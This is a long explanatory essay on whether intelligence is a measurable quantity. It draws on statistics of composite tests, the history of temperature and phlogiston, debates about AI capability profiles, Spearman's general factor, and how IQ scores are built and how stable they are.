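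Even a lorry exceeds a person on every feature only if we restrict which features count. The parody is right that the number of measures is infinite, and a person is ahead of a lorry on some of them. For example, a person has a density of about 1,000 kg per cubic metre, compared with 250 for the lorry, which is mostly empty space. The size comparison is safe only because people agree, at least roughly, on which features count towards size, and density is not one of them.

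### When the choice of features hardly matters

Nobody could measure every feature of strength, because the list is endless. People have to choose a few, and different people will choose differently. The more closely the features correlate, the less the choice matters.

Suppose two trainers each rank the same people by strength. Each trainer picks *k* tests and adds up the results, and no test appears on both lists. Each test is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of tests, whether from the same list or from different lists, has the same correlation *r*. The correlation between the two totals follows in three steps:

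1. The variance of one total is the sum of the variances of its *k* tests, which is *k*, plus a contribution of *r* from each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of different tests. This makes *k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).
2. The covariance between the two totals, which is the correlation before division by the standard deviations, has a contribution of *r* from each pairing of a test on one list with a test on the other. There are *k*² such pairings, so the covariance is *k*²*r*.
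3. Both totals have the same variance, so dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation: *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If each trainer uses ten tests and the tests correlate at 0.3, the totals correlate at 3/3.7, or 0.81. If the tests correlate at only 0.05, the totals correlate at 0.5/1.45, or 0.34. If the tests do not correlate at all, neither do the totals, however many tests each trainer uses. Alexander would abandon the word "strength" in this last case.

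With a correlation of 0.81, the two trainers can still disagree about many pairs of people. The table shows how often the second trainer would reverse the first trainer's verdict on a pair, if scores follow a normal curve.

| Gap between two people on the first total | Chance of reversal when tests correlate at 0.3 | Chance of reversal when tests correlate at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 40% | 47% |
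| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 40% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 22% |

When the tests correlate at 0.3, the trainers almost never disagree about pairs as far apart as Tyson and a grandmother, though their verdicts on closely matched people are little better than a coin toss. If the correlation is only 0.05, more than a fifth of verdicts would change with the choice of tests, even for people three standard deviations apart.

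Psychologists use the same expression, called the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how reliable a test will become if they make it longer. *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* shows that when all the questions correlate equally, the formula also gives Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how consistent the answers to a questionnaire's questions are with one another. *Spanish version of the Oral Health Impact Profile (OHIP-Sp)*, which checks a dental health questionnaire, quotes an interpretation close to the example of the trainers. Alpha is the correlation researchers should expect between the total scores on two sets of questions drawn at random from all those they could have asked.

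Real tests do not all correlate equally, and textbooks usually warn that the formula holds only for questions that are interchangeable in a strict statistical sense. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that a much weaker condition can be enough. If a researcher draws questions at random from an infinitely large pool, and the errors on different questions are uncorrelated, then under some general conditions reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test gets longer, even if the questions measure many different things. For short tests of several attributes, however, they found in simulations that the formula can overestimate the longer test's reliability.

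The result helps defenders of many-sided concepts, because people don't need a complete list of features if they can sample enough of them. It also limits what agreement can prove. With a hundred tests on each list, the two totals correlate at 0.84 even if the correlation between individual tests is only 0.05. The two trainers would then agree well about who is stronger, although they could predict almost nothing about a person's result on one test from the result on another. So when two long tests of intelligence agree, that is evidence that the abilities they sample correlate positively on average, but not that one ability lies behind all of them.

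### Who decides what is on the list

The trainers in effect drew their lists from the same pool. Critics of the comparison with size say that intelligence has no such pool. Nearly everyone would accept height, weight and volume as a short list of the features of size, they argue, but nobody can list the features of intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all those goals and environments. Suppose someone builds a model that divides mental work into types of task, weights each type, and combines a system's scores on all of them, perhaps with a rule that stops one great success from hiding serious incompetence elsewhere.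 This Model X might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

One of their examples is vision. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it is unclear whether this belongs in the same concept as solving verbal puzzles. If it does not, the concept leaves out a large part of what human brains do and of what AI researchers have tried to build. If it does, the same question arises about grasping things with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. People are also unlikely to list abilities that no person has, such as detecting electrical fields in water.

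Part of the objection applies equally to strength, which also has an endless list of features and no agreed way to weight them. Strength can still be measured because its features correlate, so one reasonable list will give much the same ranking as another. An endless list therefore doesn't by itself prevent measurement. The disagreement about vision is more serious because it concerns which features are eligible for the list.

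The earlier calculation can show how much more serious this problem is. Suppose one researcher draws ten tests from puzzles and reading, and another draws ten from vision and movement. Tests within each pool correlate at 0.3, but tests from different pools correlate at only 0.05. The covariance between the totals is then 100 × 0.05 = 5, and each total has a variance of 37, so the totals correlate at 5/37, or about 0.14. Adding more tests to each total raises the correlation only towards 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. Both researchers could therefore have highly reliable totals and still often disagree about who was more intelligent. These correlations are invented, and whether human abilities fall into such separate pools is a question for evidence. If they do, more testing won't resolve the disagreement, and the researchers would do better to use two different words for what they measure.

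Even then, some comparisons would hold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure of narrowness. Like the comparison between the car and the person, this one doesn't require exact weights, only weights that are not absurd. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a score of 3.56, but a weaker reason to distrust every statement that one system is more generally capable than another.

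### The football quotient

A different reply to Alexander accepts that features can form a useful bundle, and is about how far the bundle extends. Its example is a "football quotient", or FQ, which adds up a player's skill at dribbling, shooting and so on. FQ would be useful because it would explain much of the difference between good and bad players, and it might even predict who would do well at basketball. It would also have familiar faults, since it might be unfair to goalkeepers, and two players with the same FQ could have quite different skills.

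Suppose that the FQ has a written part about the rules and a physical part on the pitch. Among American adults, scores on the two parts would probably correlate somewhat, since people who play football tend to learn the rules. But GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that was new when Alexander wrote, might do extremely well on the written part and could not take the physical part at all. A trained monkey would fail the written part but might do passably on the pitch. So a correlation that holds among people does not have to hold when animals and AI systems are included.

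The reply attributes the correlation among people to their shared design. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, and people differ mainly in how well these work. AI systems can lack some of these parts entirely. Asking whether GPT-3, an earlier language model, was more intelligent than a self-driving car would therefore be a bad question. The reply allows that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which have similar designs. This matches Desmond and Haslam's warning that people can't infer from a sea otter's tools that it can count.

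GPT-4's zero on the pitch may reflect only its lack of a body, which makes it a less telling example. The reply therefore also cites failures unrelated to having a body, such as GPT-4's lack of long-term memory at the time. Those failures are now dated, but the argument only requires that a system can have one ability without another that nearly always accompanies it in people.

Strength has the same limit. A forklift can lift two tonnes, but it can't wrestle, throw a punch or open a jar. It is a little odd to ask whether it is stronger than Mike Tyson, and an engineer would ask instead about its maximum load or the torque of its motor. The features Alexander bundles together as strength go together in humans because human bodies share a design, but in machines they are separate quantities.

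The features bundled in size do not vary independently in this way. Everything from a person to a container ship has a height, a weight and a volume, and geometry links them. If a machine doubles in height but keeps its shape and materials, its volume and weight become eight times as great. No similar law guarantees that a system which doubles its score in mathematics will improve at cooking or at judging people's moods. The parody's word was therefore easier to work with than Alexander's. Its refutation of the bad argument is sound for any word that bundles several features, but we can easily compare people and lorries for size because of facts about size that may not be true of intelligence.

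### Weak spots that last

Daniel Reeves relied on the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a July 2025 issue of his newsletter, *AGI Friday*. He had pictured AI rising along a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein and beyond, and readers objected that AI was already far better than people at chess and arithmetic, and far worse at being a useful employee. Reeves agreed that intelligence has many sides but called the objection a quibble. He proposed to define AGI as the point at which people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. He wrote that this point would still come, though the exact moment might be hard to identify, just as it is hard to name the day on which a human baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

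This definition amounts to dominance in every ability, or at least every ability that people think to check. It avoids any argument about weights, but it is very hard to meet because a single remaining weakness disqualifies a system. Reeves noticed this difficulty himself. Adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. He therefore asked instead whether AI would acquire the kind of power over the world that lets humans irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases. That test is reasonable, but it changes the question from how many abilities a system has to what it can achieve with them.

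The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who had helped Reeves work out the argument, agreed with most of it. In a comment below the post that appears to be his, he disagrees on one point. He expects that AI systems, however skilled, will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to people and really are bad for the systems. He gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says isn't dumb but keeps falling for thoughtless conspiracy theories. He thinks systems with enough control over their work could learn to avoid their weak spots, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but that a system attempting something really big will run into some things it is very bad at.

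Particular weaknesses do disappear. In a discussion of *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, the example of a surprising failure was writing a text with an exact number of words, and one participant reported that a model had just done it correctly. Easwaran predicts that there will always be some weaknesses, even if particular ones disappear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the same, and add that an error on an easy task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

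Whether a weakness matters depends on how a task combines abilities. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A person has a 90% chance at each step. An AI system has a 99% chance at nine of them and a 20% chance at the tenth. The system's average is slightly higher, at 91.1% against 90%. But if the steps are independent, the person completes the project 35% of the time and the system only 18%. If the system finds a workaround that raises its chance at the tenth step to 60%, it completes the project 55% of the time, more often than the person, although it is still much worse at that step.

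With mental abilities, one bad weakness can undo many strengths on one task and make no difference on another. Size does not work this way, since a lorry's low density does not cancel its height. Easwaran still thinks AI is worth worrying about, but he expects the danger to look stranger than it does in most depictions, where the AI smoothly solves every problem it meets.

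## Temperature and phlogiston: one loose concept that became a quantity and one that was dropped

Physicists measured temperature for more than two centuries before anyone could define it. They ended up with a ratio scale, even though degrees can't be laid end to end like rods. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Over part of the same period, chemists relied on another loose concept, phlogiston, which they eventually abandoned. Both concepts began as names for something people had noticed about heat and fire, so comparing them can show what separates a loose concept worth keeping from one that is not.

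### From sensation to numbers

People first judged temperature by touch, which can be wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. But touch is right in clear cases, such as hot soup and snow, and anyone who wanted a better instrument had to start from those cases.

The thermoscope, a bulb and tube holding air or a liquid, with no numbers on it, was a better instrument than the skin. People had reason to trust it because its level moved in the direction they expected between snow and hot soup. They could then use it to correct the sense of touch, since its level in lukewarm water stays the same even when the water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Chang's "principle of respect" covers both steps, because it requires a new standard to agree with the old one in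 most cases but lets it overrule the old one in some.

A thermoscope only ranks temperatures, so its scale is ordinal. To put numbers on it, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. A reading of forty degrees on one instrument therefore meant nothing to the owner of another. Makers tried the melting of butter and the air of deep cellars before settling on the freezing and boiling of water.

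Investigators could check a fixed point without numbers by marking the level of a thermoscope in boiling water and seeing whether it returned to the mark the next time. It did not always return, so even a rough instrument could show that the fixed point was unreliable. Water does not boil at a constant temperature, even at a constant air pressure. The post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, by a member of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses surprise at this. Water without dissolved air can get well past 100 °C before it boils. The temperature of the steam above boiling water turned out to be steadier, so makers used that instead.

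### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Two fixed points settle where 0 and 100 go, but not where 50 goes. The simplest method is to divide the tube between them into equal parts, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. NYU reproduces Chang's figures for three liquids in the same five baths:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
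| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The baths are in the same order on all three thermometers, and the mercury and water readings have a product-moment correlation of 0.96. But the step from the second bath to the third equals the step from the third to the fourth only on the mercury thermometer. These steps are 22 and 26 degrees on the alcohol thermometer, and 21 and 31 on the water thermometer. So a very high correlation between two instruments does not show that either of them has an interval scale.

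It would be natural to check all three against the true temperature, but that takes a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws):

1. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the volume of some mercury.
2. The inference needs a law that relates the volume to the temperature.
3. Testing that law would require knowing the temperature already.

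Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to solve the problem by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, so the best thermometer would be the one that read closest to 50. But this works only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. De Luc had no independent way to check that, and it is not exactly true.

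Some people would deny that disagreement between thermometers is a problem. In the classification NYU uses, an operationalist holds that each type of thermometer defines its own temperature, so mercury and alcohol thermometers do not really disagree. A conventionalist picks one type as the standard, perhaps because it makes the laws of heat simplest. Only a realist, who thinks that at most one of the thermometers can be right, needs to find out which. People can take the same attitudes to rival tests of intelligence.

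In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without assuming a law for how their fluids expand. He built several thermometers of one type, varied the details of their construction, and put them in the same bath. If their readings disagreed, that type could not be trusted, because one bath cannot have several temperatures. Mercury thermometers made with different glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he chose air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this agreement, or comparability, a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

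Passing the test proved less than failing it, because all of Regnault's air thermometers could have shared one error. NYU lists comparability separately from the question of which liquid expands evenly, and Regnault never showed that air does. He could also have kept varying the details forever, and Mapping Ignorance reports Chang's view that at some point he had to judge the agreement good enough to work with.

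His comparisons also stopped at about 340 °C, far below the heat of a potter's kiln. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood had already made a gauge for kilns from pieces of clay, which shrink as they get hotter. He assumed that they shrink evenly, and on his scale silver melted at about 2,600 °C, compared with the modern figure of 962 °C. His critics got much closer to the truth with other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. According to a passage from Chang that NYU quotes, none of these methods had a better foundation than Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

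### A scale that belongs to no material

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on mercury, air or any other material. In 1848 he proposed one based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and calculated it from Regnault's observations. He revised it in the 1850s while working with James Joule.

The revised scale relies on an imaginary perfect engine, which takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest to a cold body. How much it turns into work depends only on how hot the two bodies are, and not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson could therefore define the ratio of the two temperatures by the amounts of heat:

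*T*(hot) / *T*(cold) = heat taken in / heat given up

A perfect engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 1,366 units of heat for every 1,000 it gave up. If the two temperatures are in the same ratio as the heats and differ by 100 degrees, then 1.366*T* − *T* = 100, where *T* is the temperature of the ice. That makes *T* about 273 degrees, and boiling water about 373. Because the zero on this scale is not a convention, a room at 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than one at 10 °C (293/283 is 1.035).

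Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson still had to connect the scale to real thermometers. They forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature. From this they could work out how far a real gas departs from an ideal gas, which would make an exact thermometer. They measured the changes with ordinary mercury thermometers, whose errors were too small to spoil the result, and used the measurements to correct air thermometers.

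Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Investigators use a measure they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. Regnault's air thermometer supplied the data for Thomson's scale, which was then used to correct the air thermometer. This work did not depend on a correct theory of heat. Carnot thought heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric, and physicists kept using their thermometers after they abandoned that theory.

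The METR post explains why agreement between instruments matters. Warm things feel a certain way, melt ice, and make both mercury and air expand. When so many effects occur together, they probably have a single cause. But two distinct properties can happen to correlate in the range people have observed, so agreement is stronger evidence if it holds over a wide range. The post contrasts inferring a cause from its effects with naming a cause first and then trying to find it.

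### A principle that fitted every result

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German professor of medicine in the early eighteenth century, held that things burn because they contain an inflammable principle, phlogiston, which leaves them as they burn. A metal heated in air turns into a dull powder, called a calx, and Stahl recognised that this is a kind of burning. His theory also explained why heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal, since charcoal was thought to be rich in phlogiston and to pass some on.

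Antoine Lavoisier called both of these discoveries eternal truths in "Reflections on Phlogiston", an essay printed in 1786 that otherwise aimed to refute the theory. *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I* (Best, 2015) translates the half that attacks phlogiston. Metals gain weight when they turn into calx, and Lavoisier had found that the gain equals the weight of the air that disappears. Stahl's phlogiston had weight, so a metal that lost it should have become lighter.

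Stahl's followers changed the theory to account for the added weight. Antoine Baumé proposed that almost pure fire replaces the lost phlogiston and adds the weight. If so, a sealed glass vessel with metal inside should get heavier as fire enters it, but sensitive balances showed no change. Pierre-Joseph Macquer accepted that air adds the weight, and redefined phlogiston as the pure matter of light. In that case, sunlight focused through a lens should turn calx back into metal, as charcoal does. For most metals it did not, even under a jar of air that could not support burning. Lavoisier wrote that Macquer had kept the name "phlogiston" but no longer used it for the same thing.

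The worst trouble came when chemists tried to say what phlogiston weighed. When charcoal burns in a closed glass vessel, heat and light escape through the glass, but the vessel weighs the same afterwards and the gas inside has gained exactly the weight of the charcoal. According to Lavoisier, Stahl's followers used the name "phlogiston" both for the weightless matter that escaped and for the matter with weight that joined the gas. They had the same problem with metals. The calx of mercury turns back into metal with heat alone, so any phlogiston it absorbs weighs nothing, but most other calces need charcoal, whose weight ends up in the products.

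Lavoisier concluded that chemists had made phlogiston "a vague principle that is not rigorously defined", which could fit any explanation. He compared it to Proteus, the Greek god who kept changing shape, because he thought chemists gave it whatever properties the latest experiment needed, even if they had given it the opposite ones for the experiment before. This kind of vagueness differs from that of "tall", which is vague because it has borderline cases.

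His ally Antoine François de Fourcroy complained, in a passage quoted in Boantza and Gal's *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, that there were nearly as many kinds of phlogiston as defenders of it. His complaint resembles Regnault's test. By 1796 Joseph Priestley, phlogiston's most stubborn supporter, would claim only that metals lose "something" when they turn into calx.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, goes further in *Fake Causality* (2007). He says that chemists used phlogiston only to explain results they had already seen, and that the theory could not rule anything out. A reader objected in the comments that the theory did make a prediction, about weight, which turned out to be false. Lavoisier's essay supports the reader, since it shows that particular versions of the theory made predictions that experiments refuted. But no experiment could rule out phlogiston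 itself, because its defenders could always use the word for something else.

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang argues that phlogiston gets too little credit, because it had detailed links to what chemists saw and did, and Lavoisier's own theory depended on caloric, which was just as hypothetical. Lavoisier explained the heat of a fire as caloric released from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. He also wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen. Chang finds it hard to say which theory fitted the observations better at the time. Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, judge the late phlogiston theories more harshly, because each of the main ones either reached an impasse or had features that even other believers in phlogiston rejected. Henry Cavendish, whose version Chang considers free of contradictions, had privately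 given up phlogiston by January 1787.

Even if Chang is right about the evidence in the 1780s, the lack of a definition does not explain why phlogiston was dropped and temperature was kept. Macquer defined phlogiston more definitely than physicists could then define temperature, and this only made his theory easier to refute. Temperature survived because independent ways of measuring it gave results that increasingly agreed, and because a reading could be used to predict other things, such as whether a piece of wax would melt. Attempts to identify phlogiston led to different substances, and the theory's clearest predictions failed.

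### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

*The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), by XiXiDu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, puts intelligence in the same class as phlogiston. XiXiDu adapted the post from an essay on the website Read the Sequences, in which Yudkowsky complains that people say "emergence" as if it explained something. XiXiDu similarly objects that people think they have explained an artificial general intelligence's advantage when they attribute it to intelligence. XiXiDu suggests deleting the word to see what is lost. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology", which predicts the same event. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" doesn't change the prediction either.

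The deletion test catches some empty sentences, but it would also exclude useful words. "The cheetah will use its speed to reach the line first" makes the same prediction as "the cheetah will reach the line first." Scott Alexander, commenting on the post under the name Yvain, defended the word "intelligence" by comparing it to a cheetah's speed. If we say that a cheetah won because it was fast, we rule out that it had a head start or that the other animals weren't trying. Similarly, if we say that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, we rule out that he merely had more soldiers or better weapons. Both explanations are informative, even though we could give deeper ones about muscles or brain cells.

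The comparison leaves out that anyone can time the cheetah on a different day. If the only evidence of its speed were that it had won this race, "it won because it was fast" would be as empty as XiXiDu claims. Another commenter raised this problem about generals. One in sixteen generals of merely equal ability would win four evenly matched battles in a row by luck. Alexander replied that four wins still make skill about 93% likely, if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand. But if only one general in twenty is good enough to win every time, the four wins raise the probability of skill only to about 46%, and that skill might be limited to battles.

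A prediction made before the result is known can answer the objection. In *Belief in Intelligence*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to predict Kasparov's moves. He could only guess the best move, and his guess would be the same for either man. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief. Similarly, he expects a friend to get him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, although he can't predict a single turn.

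That answers the charge that "good at chess" is empty. "Intelligent" is a broader claim, so it needs predictions from one kind of task to another. Alexander expects that a dog, a chimpanzee or a five-year-old, any of which would make a terrible general, would also be terrible at chess, mathematics, writing and politics. These predictions could have failed, but they are easy because the gaps in ability are so wide, and we can learn little from them about people or machines that are closer together. Psychologists have tested harder ones by using IQ scores to predict how people do at school and at work.

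XiXiDu concedes in *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but says nobody can use it to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage over people, or how large the advantage would be. "Fast" is more useful here because speed has units. A cheetah that runs at 25 metres per second will beat a man who runs at 10 by six seconds over 100 metres. Chess ratings, which are calculated from past games, similarly predict what share of the points a player will take from a given opponent. But a chess rating covers only chess, and calling someone "intelligent" gives no such margin for anything.

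## Human intelligence: how tests yield one general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman set out to measure intelligence without first deciding what it was. Researchers usually began with their own idea of "attention" or "imagination" and then looked for things related to it. Spearman instead collected abilities that could plausibly be called "intelligence" and checked which of them were correlated.

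He ranked schoolchildren in four ways. The first was by examination results, and the second was by the same results corrected for age. The third was by how bright their teachers thought they were. Teachers often said they couldn't rank a whole class, but they managed it when he asked for the brightest pupil, then the brightest of the rest, and so on. The fourth was by common sense outside school. In one village he asked the oldest child to rank the others, and had the second oldest come in as she left, so that neither knew beforehand what he wanted. He also tested how well children could tell apart musical notes, lights or weights that were nearly the same.

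At a preparatory school he found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch (telling notes apart) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, meaning that boys who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Some correlations could easily have been negative, since a boy who spends his afternoons at the piano has less time for Latin. There were exceptions, such as the school's best musician, who Spearman says was far from the top of the class. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

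Some of Spearman's other claims went too far. In the village school, the rankings for intelligence had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the tests of the senses. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered this figure, and one of his corrections raised it to 1.01, although a correlation can't exceed 1. He concluded that whatever the sensory abilities had in common was identical to whatever the measures of intelligence had in common. All his experiments together covered only 123 people.

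The positive correlations have held up much better. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 mental tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Psychologists call the single quantity that best summarises such correlations the general factor, or *g*. They find it using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that would reproduce the observed correlations.

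Most of the early evidence came from Europe and North America. Warne and Burningham therefore collected 97 samples from elsewhere, with 52,340 people, for *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). The analysis produced one factor in 71 samples and several in the other 26. These several factors were usually correlated with each other, and in 23 of those 26 samples a second round of analysis reduced them to one. The first factor accounted for an average of 46% of the variance in the test scores, about the same as in Western samples.

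### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea is easiest to see as an equation. Put every test on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and do the same for *g*. A person's score on a test is then

score = loading × *g* + specific part.

The loading measures how closely the test follows *g*. The specific part covers everything else, such as a talent for that one task or luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another.

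The correlation between two tests on this scale is the average product of people's scores on them. If the loadings are *a* and *b* and the specific parts are *s* and *t*, the product is

(*ag* + *s*)(*bg* + *t*) = *abg*² + *agt* + *bgs* + *st*.

The average of *g*² is 1, because *g* has a standard deviation of 1. The other three products average zero, because each multiplies two uncorrelated quantities. Only *ab* is left, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

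Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations are then:

- first and second: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- first and third: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- second and third: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve the first test gives its loading squared, times the other two loadings. Dividing by the third correlation removes those two loadings:

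0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

The first loading is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. So we can work out how closely a test follows *g* even though nobody has observed *g*.

Three tests provide only a weak check on the model, because they give just one estimate of each loading. Spearman's six subjects provide a better check, because the loading for Classics can be calculated with any two of the other five. This gives ten estimates from the table above, which should agree if the model is right. French and English give 0.98, French and mathematics give 0.93, and all ten range from 0.92 to 1.02. A loading above 1 is impossible under the model, so the highest figures must include some error, but the estimates are close for so small a sample.

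The model fails when two tests share something that the rest do not. Spearman saw this when he compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French exercise. The factor common to the Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the factor common to the French ones, so about a quarter of the variance each pair shared was specific to that language. As psychologists built larger collections of tests, they found many such clusters. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) report in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* that a single factor was not enough and that current models have layers. The best-known model has 17 broad abilities below *g*, including reasoning, vocabulary and knowledge, working memory and speed, though six are still tentative.

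In a layered model, a test's link to *g* passes through one of the broad abilities. If two tests load 0.8 on verbal ability, two others load 0.8 on spatial ability, and both abilities load 0.9 on *g*, then the two verbal tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.52. The general factor is still there, but it no longer accounts for everything the tests have in common.

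For *g* to account for 46% of the variance in a set of tests that all follow it equally closely, each test would need a loading of about 0.68, since 0.68² is 0.46. The other 54% of each test's variance would come from narrower abilities, special knowledge and error, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different scores.

In his 1904 paper, Spearman left open what *g* is. He later thought of it as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. The equation doesn't require *g* to be an energy, because other causes could produce the same correlations.

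### How an IQ score is made

An IQ test turns a person's answers into a number in a few steps:

1. The publisher writes questions of several kinds, such as number series, definitions and patterns with a missing piece. Trials weed out those that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, and those unrelated to the rest.
2. A norming sample takes the test. This is usually a few thousand people who resemble the population in age, sex, education and region.
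3. For each age group, the publisher works out what share of the sample scored below each possible total.
4. That share is matched with a position on a normal curve. Someone who beats 84% of their age group, for example, is one standard deviation above the mean.
5. The position is multiplied by 15 and added to 100.

A person who beats half of their age group therefore gets 100, one who beats 84% gets 115, and one who beats 98% gets about 130. Step 4 produces the bell curve of IQ scores whatever the original totals looked like, so the curve is not a discovery about intelligence.

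An IQ is therefore a rank among people of the same age, expressed in standard deviations. Height could be expressed the same way. If men have an average height of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man of 182 cm would have a "height quotient" of 115. A quotient of 0 would mean a height of about 128 cm, not zero height. A quotient of 140 is twice a quotient of 70, but men with those quotients would be about 194 cm and 161 cm tall.

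Test publishers choose to set the average IQ at 100, which makes the zero point arbitrary, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Two people's heights can be compared as a ratio using centimetres, but IQ has no underlying unit that would allow this.

Equal differences in IQ may not represent equal differences in intelligence. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, whereas going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2%. These steps are equal in intelligence only if intelligence follows a normal curve, which the publisher assumes but does not test. Treating IQ as an interval scale is convenient, but people's answers alone establish only a ranking.

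### How steady the ranking is

Different sets of tests can give nearly the same *g*. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave 436 adults three sets of tests, each designed by psychologists with a different idea of what mental ability includes. They calculated *g* separately from each set, and the three results correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

These figures are for *g* as the statistical model estimates it, with errors and the parts specific to particular tests removed. The IQ scores that people receive from two tests agree less closely. Long lists of tests will also agree even if the individual tests correlate only weakly, as with the two trainers who ranked people by strength. But those trainers drew their tests from one pool, while the designers here chose their own, so it seems to matter little which reasonable set of written and spoken puzzles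 a psychologist uses. All three sets were still familiar mental tests, and none of them measured how well people cook or comfort a friend.

IQ scores are less precise than measurements of height. The average reliability in the studies that Breit and colleagues collected was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for height in the earlier example. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so a single score is typically off by about 5 points. If one person's true score is 5 points above another's, testing each of them once will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. For an equally large gap in height (a third of a standard deviation, or about 2.3 cm), the chance was 5%.

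Breit and colleagues mainly studied how well people keep their rank in test scores over the years. They combined 1,288 correlations between earlier and later scores, from 205 samples with more than 87,000 people. For people first tested at 20 and tested again five years later, the correlation for general intelligence was 0.80, higher than for any narrower ability. If scores follow a normal curve, about one pair of people in five would swap places between the two tests. Much of the swapping is due to test error, because correcting for a reliability of 0.89 would raise the correlation to about 0.90.

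Scores from early childhood are a poor guide to later ones. The correlation between earlier and later scores is low before school age, rises quickly through childhood and levels off at around age 20. Breit and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual, such as placing a child in a special programme. They expect the correlation to reach that level only after the age of seven, and then only when the tests are a short time apart. Most of their data came from North America and Europe, so it is less clear how well the pattern holds elsewhere.

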